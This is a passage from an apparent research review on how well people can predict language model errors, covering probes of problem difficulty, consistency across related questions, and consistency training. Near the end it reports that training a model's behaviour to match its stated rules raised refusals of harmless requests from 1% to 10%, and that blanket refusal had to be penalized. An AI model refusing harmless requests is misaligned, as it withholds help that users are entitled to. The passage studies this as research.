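divided by its highest possible average. A larger α puts more weight on doubting the model when it is wrong. With α = 1, which suits a person who uses the model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a person who requires 99% confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379. The best score at that setting was 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca.

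That reversal appears in the data, but it is small. At the strict setting, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions that the model gets wrong. People would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so they would have been overconfident in either one. The beliefs in this comparison were BERT's estimates, not people's direct answers, and all eight models date from 2023 or earlier.

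One of the examples resembles a failure of smoothness. Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions three soccer players held after a series of swaps, which made participants more confident that it would correctly answer a very similar question about the same players, but it got that one wrong. People may expect a model to have similar chances of success on similar questions, but a Lipschitz bound on its output doesn't guarantee this, because the correct answers may differ.

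### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

People often judge a model's chances by how hard they find the question themselves. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that a model's internal activity contains information about both how hard a problem is for people and how hard it is for the model, which can differ. They used problems from a mathematics competition for secondary-school students and measured difficulty for people from the competition results. Before a model began its answer, a probe (a linear formula fitted to the model's internal values) estimated either the problem's difficulty for students or the model's chance of success.

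The estimates of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' results. Estimates of the model's success were less accurate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64, but they predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did.

When the model reasoned for longer, the problems it found hard matched those students found hard less closely. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the correlation between the probe's estimate of the model's difficulty and the students' difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.45 at the highest. The model still wrote more reasoning for problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a user who took a long answer as a sign that the model was struggling would often be wrong.

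A probe could warn users about likely failures, as the detectors described earlier do for images. But when GPT-OSS-20B used more reasoning on other mathematics problems, a linear probe became less reliable. The share of problems the model solved rose from 87% to 92%, while the chance that the probe ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one fell from 78% to 64%.

### Consistency on easy questions

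Newer models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but the mistakes that remain are hard to foresee. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 136 families of four related questions. The questions in a family differed in names, layout or other details, and sometimes in their correct answers, but required the same skill. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions correctly in four runs of each.

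The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all 16 answers in a family had to be right, their average score was 86%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones under this test. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 98% to 92%, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%.

Assuming that these models will always answer correctly already predicts them well, so a better method has to identify the few questions they get wrong. Testing a model on a similar question helps little with this. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four versions of a question were unrelated, it would get all four right in 77% of these families, and it actually did so in 81%. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the failures came from only one version.

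A model's failure on a question was easier to predict from other models' failures on that question than from the model's own results on similar ones. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, but the other three versions produced few errors. A person who wants to check an answer may therefore learn more by giving the exact question to a second model than by giving a similar question to the first.

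People's sense of difficulty was a misleading guide to which kinds of question the models would get wrong. Across 19 kinds, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that at least one model got wrong, which may exaggerate the contrast. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

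In 8% of wrong answers, the models changed their output too little. They gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers changed its key detail, or accepted a false premise. A tighter Lipschitz bound would not prevent such errors and could make them more common. More reasoning improved consistency without any such constraint. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families rose from 63% to 81% at a higher reasoning setting.

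### Consistency training and the missing human test

A brief search found no experiment in which people predicted the outputs of a language model trained to be smoother, more consistent or more nearly linear, though a fuller search might find one. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had rated as more likely, but the study compared kinds of explanation for a single model.

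The closest work to such a test is *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to be consistent with its description of itself. The model generates a rule for handling a type of request, such as refusing to write discriminatory text, and separately responds to a request of that type. A panel of AI judges scores how well the response fits the rule. Training can then change the rule, the behaviour or both to make them agree better.

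Pres and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict whether Llama 3.1 would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rules. They divided the gain in accuracy from the rules by the largest gain possible. Training the rules to fit the behaviour raised this score from −0.09 to 0.81. If Gemini were right 70% of the time without the rules, a score of 0.81 would mean it was right 94% of the time with them.

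Training the behaviour to fit the rules instead gave a score of −0.29, meaning that the rules made Gemini's predictions worse. Constraining the model's behaviour therefore helped the predictor less than giving it a more accurate description. The training made the model safer, cutting the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

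Consistency of this kind also differs from smoothness, because it links a rule to a response, not similar inputs to similar outputs. But both can be achieved trivially, since a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent, and a constant function satisfies every Lipschitz bound. Pres and colleagues had to penalize needless refusals to prevent blanket refusal.

A fair human test would be hard to run with the larger bounded transformers, because the one with a bound of 10 has little more than half the baseline's accuracy. The small Shakespeare models would be a better starting point, since one of them met a strict bound with no apparent drop in performance. Researchers could show people a line of text, change a few characters and ask them whether each model's next character would change.
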